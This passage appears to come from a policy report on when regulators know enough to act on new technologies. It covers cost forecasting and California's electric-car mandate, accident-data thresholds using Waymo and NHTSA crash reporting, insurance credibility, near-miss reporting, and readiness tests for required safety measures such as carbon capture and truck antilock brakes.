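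Even so, a forecast this loose can help to set a deadline. Suppose a rule would work only if the price of solar modules fell by half. On trend alone, that would take about seven years. With the doubled variance, the chance that the price will be at or below that level is about two in three after ten years and about four in five after fifteen. The regulator can then decide how much risk of an unworkable deadline to accept.

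Technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. Milk got cheaper by about 2% a year with a σ of only 0.02, while transistors got cheaper by almost 40% a year with a σ of 0.24. Across the 53 technologies, σ rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly fall in log cost, so a regulator will rarely find a technology whose costs are falling both fast and predictably.

The forecasts also look more accurate than a regulator's would be, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, including nuclear electricity. An official looking at a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will turn out like solar power or like nuclear power. Expert opinion may not help much. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

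### California's electric car mandate

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution agency, ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their California sales of cars and small trucks from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Only battery-powered cars could meet the standard, so the Board was relying on a battery price it could not forecast. The technology that eventually succeeded, the lithium-ion battery, had no price history when the Board set its deadlines, because Sony did not sell the first ones until 1991.

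The California Air Resources Board's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (1996) records that the Board was unsure about both the cost of zero-emission cars and the demand for them, and that it promised to review the programme every two years. By 1995 it had conflicting evidence. Carmakers presented research putting the market below 1% of sales, while a study from the University of California at Davis found enough buyers to meet the 2% and 5% quotas. One consultancy said the mandate would cost California $20 billion by 2010. Another's estimates ranged from a saving of $2,000 to a cost of about $10,000 for each ton of pollution avoided.

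The Board also appointed four battery experts, who visited nine manufacturers and reported in December 1995. They found that lead-acid batteries would be ready for 1998, though carmakers thought the short range would keep sales below the quotas. Better batteries, such as nickel-metal hydride and lithium-ion, could be in commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. Carmakers warned that disappointing early cars could "poison the well" for later ones.

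In 1996 the Board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide from 2001 and to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on California's roads between 1998 and 2000. In 1998 the Board also let large carmakers meet up to six of the 2003 quota's ten percentage points with very clean cars that still had some emissions.

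A second panel looked at whether batteries would be ready for 2003. Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur (2000), in *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles*, found that nickel-metal hydride batteries worked well and could probably last as long as the car. They cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage, but the panel expected this to fall to about $350 if factories made 10,000 packs a year and to $225–250 at 100,000. Even at the higher volume, a pack would cost about $5,000 too much for an electric car to match a petrol car's lifetime costs. The panel thought a breakthrough that closed this gap was unlikely for six to eight years. It expected lithium-ion batteries to cost even more at first, and the ones being tested lasted only two to four years.

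Battery makers and carmakers had produced separate cost estimates for nickel-metal hydride batteries, and the panel took their close agreement as "an indication of the technology's relative maturity". *CARB Battery Panel Report Shows Technology Ready, Realistic* (2000), a statement on the panel's findings by supporters of the mandate, went further and said that the batteries were ready and that the main problem was a lack of cars to buy. The battery was technically mature, and its costs were settled in that nobody expected them to change much, but they were too high for the mandate.

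A third panel reported in *Status and Prospects for Zero Emissions Vehicle Technology* (Kalhammer, Kopf and colleagues, 2007) that nickel-metal hydride batteries for electric cars cost at least as much as in 2000, and that lithium-ion costs were probably near the levels projected that year. The panel found no major battery maker interested in lithium-ion batteries for full-size electric cars. It expected sales of these cars to reach tens of thousands a year in 2015 and hundreds of thousands in 2030.

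Tesla Motors, then a start-up about to deliver its first car, disagreed. In *Response to the CARB ZEV Expert Panel Position*, Simpson (2008) wrote on Tesla's behalf that small lithium-ion cells like those in laptops already sold for $300–350 per kilowatt-hour, far less than large cells designed for cars. The panel knew that some firms were building packs from thousands of these small cells but considered the approach inherently expensive. Tesla had an obvious interest in the argument, but it was closer to the truth on timing. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reported that global sales of electric vehicles passed 500,000 in 2015 and that leading manufacturers were paying about $300 per kilowatt-hour for complete packs. It projected that these firms would pay less than $200 from 2020 (ICCT, 2016). The sales figure may include plug-in hybrids, which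 the panel treated separately, but the panel's forecast still looks far too slow.

The panels were right about the near term. The best case of 1995 did not happen, and there was no breakthrough in the six to eight years after 2000. They were also less wrong about prices than their sales forecast suggests. Anderman and colleagues had estimated that a nickel-metal hydride pack would cost at least $265 per kilowatt-hour in mass production, which is not far from what leading firms paid for lithium-ion packs in 2015, even before adjusting for inflation. The panels misjudged which battery would reach that price. Price per kilowatt-hour also didn't account for weight. By Simpson's figures, Tesla's pack stored 118 watt-hours per kilogram, about twice as much as the nickel-metal hydride packs of 2000, so a car could carry enough battery to go much further.

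Cost estimates did agree more closely for the battery whose costs were more settled. Estimates for nickel-metal hydride agreed in 2000, and its costs barely changed afterward. Estimates for lithium-ion still differed widely almost a decade later. A National Academies report lists figures published in 2009 that range from $700 to $1,500 per kilowatt-hour, while the 2007 panel estimated about $500. But nickel-metal hydride lost out to lithium-ion, so an official who waits for estimates to agree may end up writing rules around a technology that has stopped improving.

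### Whether a mandate moves the curve

If costs fall as output grows, a rule that forces firms to make more units will itself lower the cost, and a regulator who waits for the price to fall first may wait a long time. By 2000 California had about 1,400 electric cars with advanced batteries. A quota that added 10,000 more would have raised the total about eightfold, or three doublings. If the cost fell 20% with each doubling, that alone would roughly halve it. The same 10,000 cars would make almost no difference once millions were on the road. A mandate therefore lowers costs most early on, when forecasts are least reliable.

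This argument depends on rising output being what makes costs fall. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts assume only that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, as in Moore's law for computer chips. If the cause is time and general scientific progress, a regulator can wait for a cheaper product. The forecasting record doesn't show which explanation is right. Farmer and Lafond report that an earlier test of the two approaches on similar data ended in a rough tie, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two approaches' errors are highly correlated. The likely reason is that total output often grows by a fairly constant percentage. If it grows by 30% a year and b is 0.32, costs fall by about 8% every year, and both laws fit equally well. A mandate would break this pattern by making output jump, so past data are little help in predicting what would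 happen next.

The evidence from California is mixed. The 1995 panel concluded that the mandate had substantially accelerated investment in batteries, and almost everyone the Board consulted agreed that electric cars would have progressed more slowly without it. Anderman and colleagues estimated that the leading developers spent more than $500 million between 1995 and 2000. Some of this work proved useful for hybrids instead. Panasonic EV Energy, which began by making nickel-metal hydride batteries for electric cars, saw no business case for expanding that line and became a leading supplier of batteries for hybrids, including the Toyota Prius.

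A 2007 study from the Public Policy Institute of California was much more critical, finding that the programme had done little to make private firms improve the cost or performance of battery-electric cars. Simpson saw substantial progress, but argued that full-size battery cars would have been much further along if the rule, as it stood by 2008, had given carmakers more reason to work on them. Research money had gone elsewhere. The two views can be reconciled, because the mandate drew money into batteries while firms believed in its deadlines, but stopped doing so for electric cars as the deadlines moved. It never led to the production volume that was supposed to lower prices. In 2000 battery makers would not build large factories without orders, and carmakers were delaying orders because they doubted that people would buy the cars. A firm quota might have ended this standoff, but someone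 would have had to bear a loss of several thousand dollars per car.

The promise to review the programme every two years meant the Board would not have to enforce an impossible quota, but it also gave carmakers reason to think the quota might be dropped. In 1996 the Board's staff acknowledged that some California companies had made business plans based on the original dates and could lose their investments.

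Much of the learning that made electric cars affordable probably came from making batteries for consumer electronics. Anderman and colleagues count about 380 million small lithium-ion cells sold in 1999, mostly for laptops, phones and similar devices, and Tesla's first cars used cells of this type. If a technology's main component also sells in a large consumer market, its cost may fall whatever the regulator does, and a mandate adds little to the learning. Hardly anyone buys a scrubber for a power station chimney unless a rule requires it, so waiting for scrubbers to become cheap on their own makes much less sense.

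### How well regulators predict the cost of their own rules

Most rules do not require a whole new product, and an agency usually estimates their cost itself before it acts. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared such estimates with later studies of what the rules actually cost. Of the 25 environmental and workplace safety rules they studied, agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated the total cost of 6. In each of ten surveys of regulatory costs, the predicted cost exceeded the actual cost in most cases.

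When a rule costs less than predicted, regulators should not assume they can worry less about cost, because the rule may also have cleaned up less and brought smaller benefits. Total cost is the cost of each unit of pollution avoided multiplied by the number of units. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies often got the number of units wrong, because some firms did not comply or because the agencies misjudged what emissions would have been without the rule. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, estimates of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high.

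The exception was rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, for which agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit. A well-known case outside this comparison is the American programme for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Early industry estimates were as high as $1,500 per ton, but by early 1999 permits to emit a ton were trading at about $150. In the journal version of their paper, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) name unanticipated innovation as an important cause of overestimates, especially for incentive-based rules. Firms that can choose how to comply will look for the cheapest method, including any that did not exist when the agency made its estimate.

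Some of the overestimation comes from procedure. Agencies may deliberately publish a maximum instead of a best guess, or may soften a rule after estimating its cost without updating the figure. Companies also have much more reason to point out an estimate that is too low than one that is too high. Harrington and colleagues could only use rules that someone had studied afterwards, and such studies are scarce, partly because agencies have no duty to do them and might be embarrassed by the results. Their sample of 25 rules is enough to cast doubt on the idea that costs are always lower than forecast, but too small to give a reliable correction factor.

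If a rule lets firms choose their own method, officials can reasonably expect the cost per unit to be lower than an estimate based on today's equipment, and they need not wait for any single technology's price to settle. They have less reason to expect this if the rule names the equipment, because firms cannot switch to something cheaper. California's original mandate was between the two. It set a performance standard of zero emissions, but for years only battery-electric cars could meet it, so its cost depended on the price of batteries.

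## How much incident data is enough

A regulator who knows what a rule will cost still needs to know how much harm the technology does without it. The usual evidence is a count of accidents. The count alone can't establish how much harm the technology does or whether it has matured, though officials may take a low, steady count as a sign that it has. If a company's delivery robots had 40 accidents last year, that could be alarming or excellent, depending on what the company calls an accident, whether it had to report every one, how far the robots travelled, and how often human couriers have accidents on the same streets.

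### What a count needs before it is evidence

Driverless cars in the United States show how much work it takes to meet these conditions. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served the order on 108 companies, from carmakers to robotics and ride-hailing firms. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find safety defects and did not design the order to measure crash rates.

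The original definition of a crash, used until 2025, was so broad that it included a driverless car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, tried to make the two sets of records comparable. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the driverless-car reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

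The result depends heavily on whether the comparison counts only police-reportable crashes or every reported crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. If its reports resembled everyone else's, counting all of them would have put its crash rate nearly 50% above the human rate.

The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so outsiders don't know how far a company's cars have driven unless it publishes the figure. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. The filtered data contained 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's. Without mileage for the other two, these counts can't show which fleet was safest.

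Even with good mileage figures, an analyst can easily pick the wrong comparison. Waymo points out that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right one. Using the first would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look about three-quarters more dangerous. Location matters even more. Waymo estimates the human rate for injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

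NHTSA has also changed what companies must report. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing substantive. The second introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third took effect in June 2025 and affected crash counts much more. Companies must now report a driverless-car crash with only property damage if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car did the striking (NHTSA, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*). For cars with driver assistance, they no longer have to report a crash merely because the car needed towing, a change Consumer Reports criticised in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

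NHTSA expects the changes to cut the yearly paperwork from about 31,000 hours to 19,000, and says it kept the reports that had most informed its safety reviews. That may be sensible for an agency looking for defects, but anyone studying trends can no longer directly compare counts from before and after the change. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could mean that the cars had improved or only that minor bumps no longer counted. In 2021, the national count rose from zero to hundreds because reporting had begun. NHTSA has also dropped the monthly reports in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report, so it is now harder to tell a month without crashes from a month in which a company failed to file.

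### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose each trip has the same chance p of ending in an accident, and the trips are independent. The chance of n trips without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The answer is close to:

upper bound on p = 3/n

A record without accidents can put an upper limit on the accident rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. After n trips without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 trips and 0.1% after 3,000.

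Commercial spaceflight shows how little a short record can establish. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2024) counts 29 American suborbital flights with people on board by April 2024 and one catastrophic failure, which the FAA defines as an accident that kills or seriously injures someone on board. The failure occurred on a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo and killed one crew member. One failure in 29 flights is a rate of about 3.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The rate also depends on the definition of failure, since no paying passenger had died.

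None of the dozen or so orbital flights had failed catastrophically, but with so few flights, the true failure rate could have been as high as 22%. American airlines have fewer than 0.3 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights. A company would need about a million flights without an accident to show that a spacecraft was that safe.

NASA requires the private spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. Proving this by flying would require about 810 flights without losing a crew. At the rate the whole American industry flew from 2021 to early 2024, that would take a century. NASA therefore applies the standard to a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates a design's chance of failure without waiting for accidents.

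In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to go without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

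| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column gives the mileage needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, allowing for some accidents. The figures are large because a fleet that is 20% safer still has 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles, and it takes a lot of driving to tell that from 1.09. If the cars were far safer than people, less mileage would show they were better, but measuring their own death rate precisely would take even more, because there would be so few deaths to count.

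Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human rate were fixed and known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it could keep falling as ordinary cars improve. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and recommended simulations, other tests and rules designed to change as evidence arrived.

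### What driverless mileage can settle

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. This does not show that the cars match human drivers on deaths. That figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on the average death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city driving and leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

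There is much more evidence about less severe harms. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

The result for injuries doesn't depend on any one assumption. Waymo raised the human figure because NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, human drivers would still be expected to have about 700 injury crashes, almost four times as many as Waymo. Airbag crashes also fell by about as much as injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, which suggests that injuries didn't fall just because driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt.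 IIHS, using its own filter on an earlier 50 million miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 82%. Both figures are based on reports that Waymo filed, although NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent.

There were few serious crashes, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. A fleet with three serious crashes could plausibly average up to about nine over this distance in the long run, which is still far below 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, so the count may rise as more reports arrive.

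Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. They had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, but that difference is too small to be statistically significant. These counts include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 serious crashes from one period and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off. A rule about driving software would not have prevented that crash, but a regulator who knew only the totals could not have known this.

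The data also barely cover some conditions. Waymo has driven little on freeways, and none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. For companies that do not publish their mileage, even the injury rate is unknown.

To fill the gap in data on deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would not repeat common human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because all of the crashes came from human driving.

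Crash rates leave out some of the harm driverless cars can cause. If a patient dies because a driverless car held up the ambulance, the death isn't counted. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told driverless-car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and that the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month. A week later, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the government was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

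NHTSA did not need an incident rate to make this demand. A few well-documented cases can show that a fault exists and keeps recurring, which is enough reason to have it fixed. Rates matter when regulators are judging whether the technology as a whole is safe enough to allow, or safer than what it replaces.

### When the system changes faster than the data accumulate

The arithmetic above assumes that the risk stays the same from one trip to the next. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) warned that any software update or change in where and how the cars operate could invalidate earlier experience.

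How much incident data is enough depends on the harm. In the four cities that Waymo has reported on since 2025, its cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 350 injury crashes, 19 of them serious, at the rates Waymo uses, and would cause about one death at the national rate. Six months of driving is therefore enough to test whether the current cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but not whether they kill fewer. If the software changed significantly every week, each version would drive only about 3.5 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 13 injury crashes and probably no serious ones.

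Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine several manufacturers' systems. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the service has grown so fast. Discarding all earlier mileage after each update would be too strict, since most updates presumably change little of the car's behaviour. But a pooled average can hide a sudden change in safety. If a bad update doubled the rate of injury crashes for a week, Waymo's overall figure would rise from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles. To judge whether the next version is safe, a regulator has to look at both the record of earlier versions and how the company tests the new one before release.

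### What insurance cover shows

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their willingness to cover a technology might seem to be good evidence that somebody has measured it. Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers, have a traditional test of whether there are enough claims to rely on. If claims arrive independently, a count of n claims typically varies by about √n, so the relative error shrinks as the count grows. To be 90% sure that the observed rate is within 5% of the true one, an actuary needs:

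n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

Here 1.645 is used because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula with looser precision. To know a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, they need data on (1.96 / 0.20)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

If the new data contain n claims, and n is below 1,082, the actuary gives them a weight of √(n/1,082) and gives the remaining weight to data on a related risk. Suppose ordinary taxis produce four claims per million miles, and a new driverless fleet has produced one per million, based on 100 claims. The weight is about 0.3, so the insurer would price the fleet as if it produced 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.1, claims per million miles. The insurer can offer cover long before it knows the fleet's true rate, because it charges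 for much of the risk of an ordinary taxi. A regulator therefore learns little from the existence of a policy, and much more from a price that has moved close to what the fleet's own record justifies.

This standard is stricter than a regulator usually needs. If each of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes had led to one claim, an actuary would give them a weight of only about 0.4, yet that data leaves little doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The standard is also too lenient in one way, because it considers only the number of claims, not their size. If a few claims are enormous, estimating the average cost requires many more claims.

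Insurance claims are also useful because they provide a check that does not rely on crash reports. Waymo cites a study led by Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, which found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study covering 25 million miles found some injury claims, as one would expect over a longer distance, but still 92% fewer than for human drivers. Compared only with recent models of human-driven car, which have better safety equipment, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

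Insurance can become available early for reasons unrelated to how well insurers understand the risk. The law may require it, as it does for most drivers. The policy may have a low limit or exclude the worst outcomes, or the government may take on the largest losses. In 1957, when the United States had hardly any experience of running commercial nuclear power stations, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and promised public money beyond what private insurers would pay. Insurers could then cover nuclear plants without knowing how likely a major accident was.

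Insurers can also withdraw cover when a technology hasn't changed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism because they realised that they could face many huge losses at once. Congress created a federal backstop the following year. A regulator needs to see the limits, exclusions and price of insurance before drawing conclusions from whether it is available.

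### Learning from near misses

For some hazards, the first accident is the disaster that a rule is supposed to prevent. A regulator therefore cannot wait for accident data, and a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. In aviation, collecting reports of near misses partly solves this problem.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

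The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was designed to close this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts remove details that identify the reporter, send out alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

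Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a hazard can show up in the reports years before it kills anyone. But reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate. If reports of a particular mistake double, pilots may be making it more often, or they may be more willing to report it because they have come to trust the reporting system. A regulator who assumed that every rise meant safety was getting worse could penalise an industry for reporting more honestly.

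The approach also depends on companies being willing to tell their rivals what went wrong. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on a RAND report, notes that spaceflight companies may hold back lessons and mishap data for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

Not every minor incident is a near miss. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Thousands of parking-lot bumps might reveal very little about fatal crashes, because they probably have different causes. The United crew's escape was informative because it had the same cause as the TWA crash. Near-miss reports won't reveal a hazard that doesn't first cause smaller incidents like this one.

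## Whether safety measures and standards are ready to be required

Crash data can show that a product hurts people without showing that anyone knows how to prevent the harm. Before regulators require a safety measure such as a brake, a filter or a test, they have to judge whether it works. The measure may be much less mature than the product it is meant for. In 1975, for example, American rules effectively required heavy trucks, an established product, to have antilock brakes that were not yet mature.

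### The "adequately demonstrated" test

American air pollution law turns this judgement into a formal test. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission limits for industrial plants such as power stations and cement works. *Defining "Adequately Demonstrated"* (Adler and Stawasz, 2024) explains that each limit must reflect what plants could achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that "has been adequately demonstrated". The EPA must also consider the cost.

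The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to these limits, worked out much of the test's meaning in the 1970s. In *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), which concerned sulphuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers, the court asked whether the EPA had exercised its discretion in a reasoned way. It also explained that the EPA must show that the system has been demonstrated, while the limit only has to be achievable. The agency therefore needs a reasonably reliable and affordable system and an explanation of why plants that install it could meet the limit, but it does not have to find a plant that already meets the limit every day.

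The EPA can extrapolate from a technology's demonstrated performance when it sets a pollution limit. Suppose a pilot unit treats 5% of a power station's exhaust and removes 90% of a pollutant. To base a limit on it, the EPA would have to explain why a unit twenty times larger should perform as well for years, while the station's output and fuel vary. In a 1999 case about boilers, the D.C. Circuit let the agency draw on a technology's performance in another industry but ruled out speculation. If the explanation is inadequate, the court usually sends the limit back to the EPA. It sent back the first limits for new cement plants, then upheld them in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975) after the agency had answered its questions.

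A stricter test, such as widespread use, would have blocked some successful rules. When the EPA first limited sulphur dioxide from new power stations, only one vendor sold scrubbers and only three stations used them. The numbers later rose to 16 vendors and 119 facilities. Demand for scrubbers comes from rules, so an agency that waited for widespread use might have waited indefinitely.

The current dispute is about carbon dioxide. In 2024 the EPA set limits on the basis that long-running coal stations and new gas turbines in near-constant use could capture 90% of their emissions. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA (2025) proposed to repeal them, arguing that 90% capture was neither adequately demonstrated nor reasonable in cost, and that the infrastructure it needs was extremely unlikely to be in place by the January 2032 deadline. The Iowa Attorney General (2025) agreed on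 behalf of a group of states. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), replied that the 2024 finding was correct and that the EPA was unlawfully inventing a new standard for demonstration. They also pointed out that the agency had not questioned whether transport and storage of the gas were demonstrated. Both sides could be right about the infrastructure, since engineers may know how to build the pipelines even if they can't be finished by 2032.

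The EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* records that the agency's head signed a partial repeal on 14 September 2026. The agency proposed ending all greenhouse gas limits for these plants the same day. Health and environmental groups sued within days, and a coalition of states and cities followed on 1 October. *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November and that the court had not ruled on the merits by early November. SEJ's *Trump's Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) notes that the government will probably have to attack a technology it has at other times subsidised and promoted.

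The EPA said its 2024 finding on carbon capture had been a mistake, not that the technology had got worse since then. Officials applying the same statutory words to the same technology reached opposite conclusions within two and a half years. An official finding that a remedy is or isn't ready is therefore weak evidence without the reasoning and data behind it.

### Antilock brakes for trucks

In 1970 federal officials proposed that a truck travelling at 60 miles per hour should be able to stop within 217 feet on a dry road, staying in a 12-foot lane and without any wheel locking for more than a moment. The Ninth Circuit's *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) documents how the safety rule failed. Large trucks had needed far longer distances to stop, so manufacturers had to fit stronger front brakes. To keep the wheels from locking, they added antilock devices,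 small computers that sense when a wheel is about to lock and briefly release the brake. NHTSA insisted that its rule, Standard 121, did not require these devices, but the court found that in practice manufacturers could not comply without them.

NHTSA had some grounds for confidence because some cars and aircraft already used antilock devices and some trucks easily met the required stopping distance. It also postponed the rule several times and relaxed the distance to 258 feet before the rule took effect for trucks in March 1975.

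The serious problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference made some antilock devices malfunction. Warning lights flashed constantly or not at all, and some drivers disconnected them. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses when they arrived. In spot checks of a few vehicles, the haulage firm Consolidated Freightways found 65% of the devices on its trailers malfunctioning, and General Motors found 59% out of action. A failed device could leave a new truck more dangerous than an old one, because the stronger front brakes might then lock the wheels or pull the truck to one side.

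NHTSA had done almost no reliability testing before Standard 121 took effect, and afterwards it tested three tractor-trailers. Otherwise it relied on assurances from some manufacturers and on the absence of reported crashes. In April 1978 the court ruled that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect. The judges accepted that trucks needed better brakes and that antilock devices would help once perfected. But they barred NHTSA from enforcing the antilock requirement until it had convincing data on the reliability and safety of trucks in use. The rest of Standard 121 survived, as Levin (1978) explained in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer maker.

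The test method was immature too. Standard 121 specified the test track's slipperiness using a tyre that nobody made any more. The friction of a surface also changes with time and use, so a vehicle could pass on its manufacturer's track and fail on the government's.

The ruling nearly ended American production of antilock brakes. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy* (1995), one supplier went from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 in 1984. Development continued in Europe, where about 4.5% of trucks and tractors had antilock brakes by 1987. NHTSA studied the European and Australian experience, then started its own trial in 1988. Clarke's *Reliability, maintainability and durability of heavy truck ABS systems* describes that trial as a necessary step before the agency could reconsider the requirement. Seventeen fleets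 in six cities ran 200 tractors with antilock brakes for two years, and NHTSA compared their maintenance with that of 88 tractors without them.

In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to begin a new rulemaking on truck brakes, and in March 1995 the agency required antilock brakes again. The requirement applied to new tractors from March 1997 and to most other new heavy vehicles from 1998 or 1999.

| | Evidence before the court in 1978 | Evidence in 1995 |
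|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's trials in service | Three tractor-trailers over about three months | 200 tractors over 39.8 million miles, and 50 trailers |
| Failures | 48% to 65% of devices not working in three spot checks | 19 major components replaced on 200 tractors in two years |
| Effect of a failure | Strong front brakes could make the truck unstable | The truck normally kept its ordinary brakes |
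| Test of compliance | A stopping distance, on a surface defined by an obsolete tyre | Staying in lane on a slippery curve, on a surface measured with a current standard tyre |

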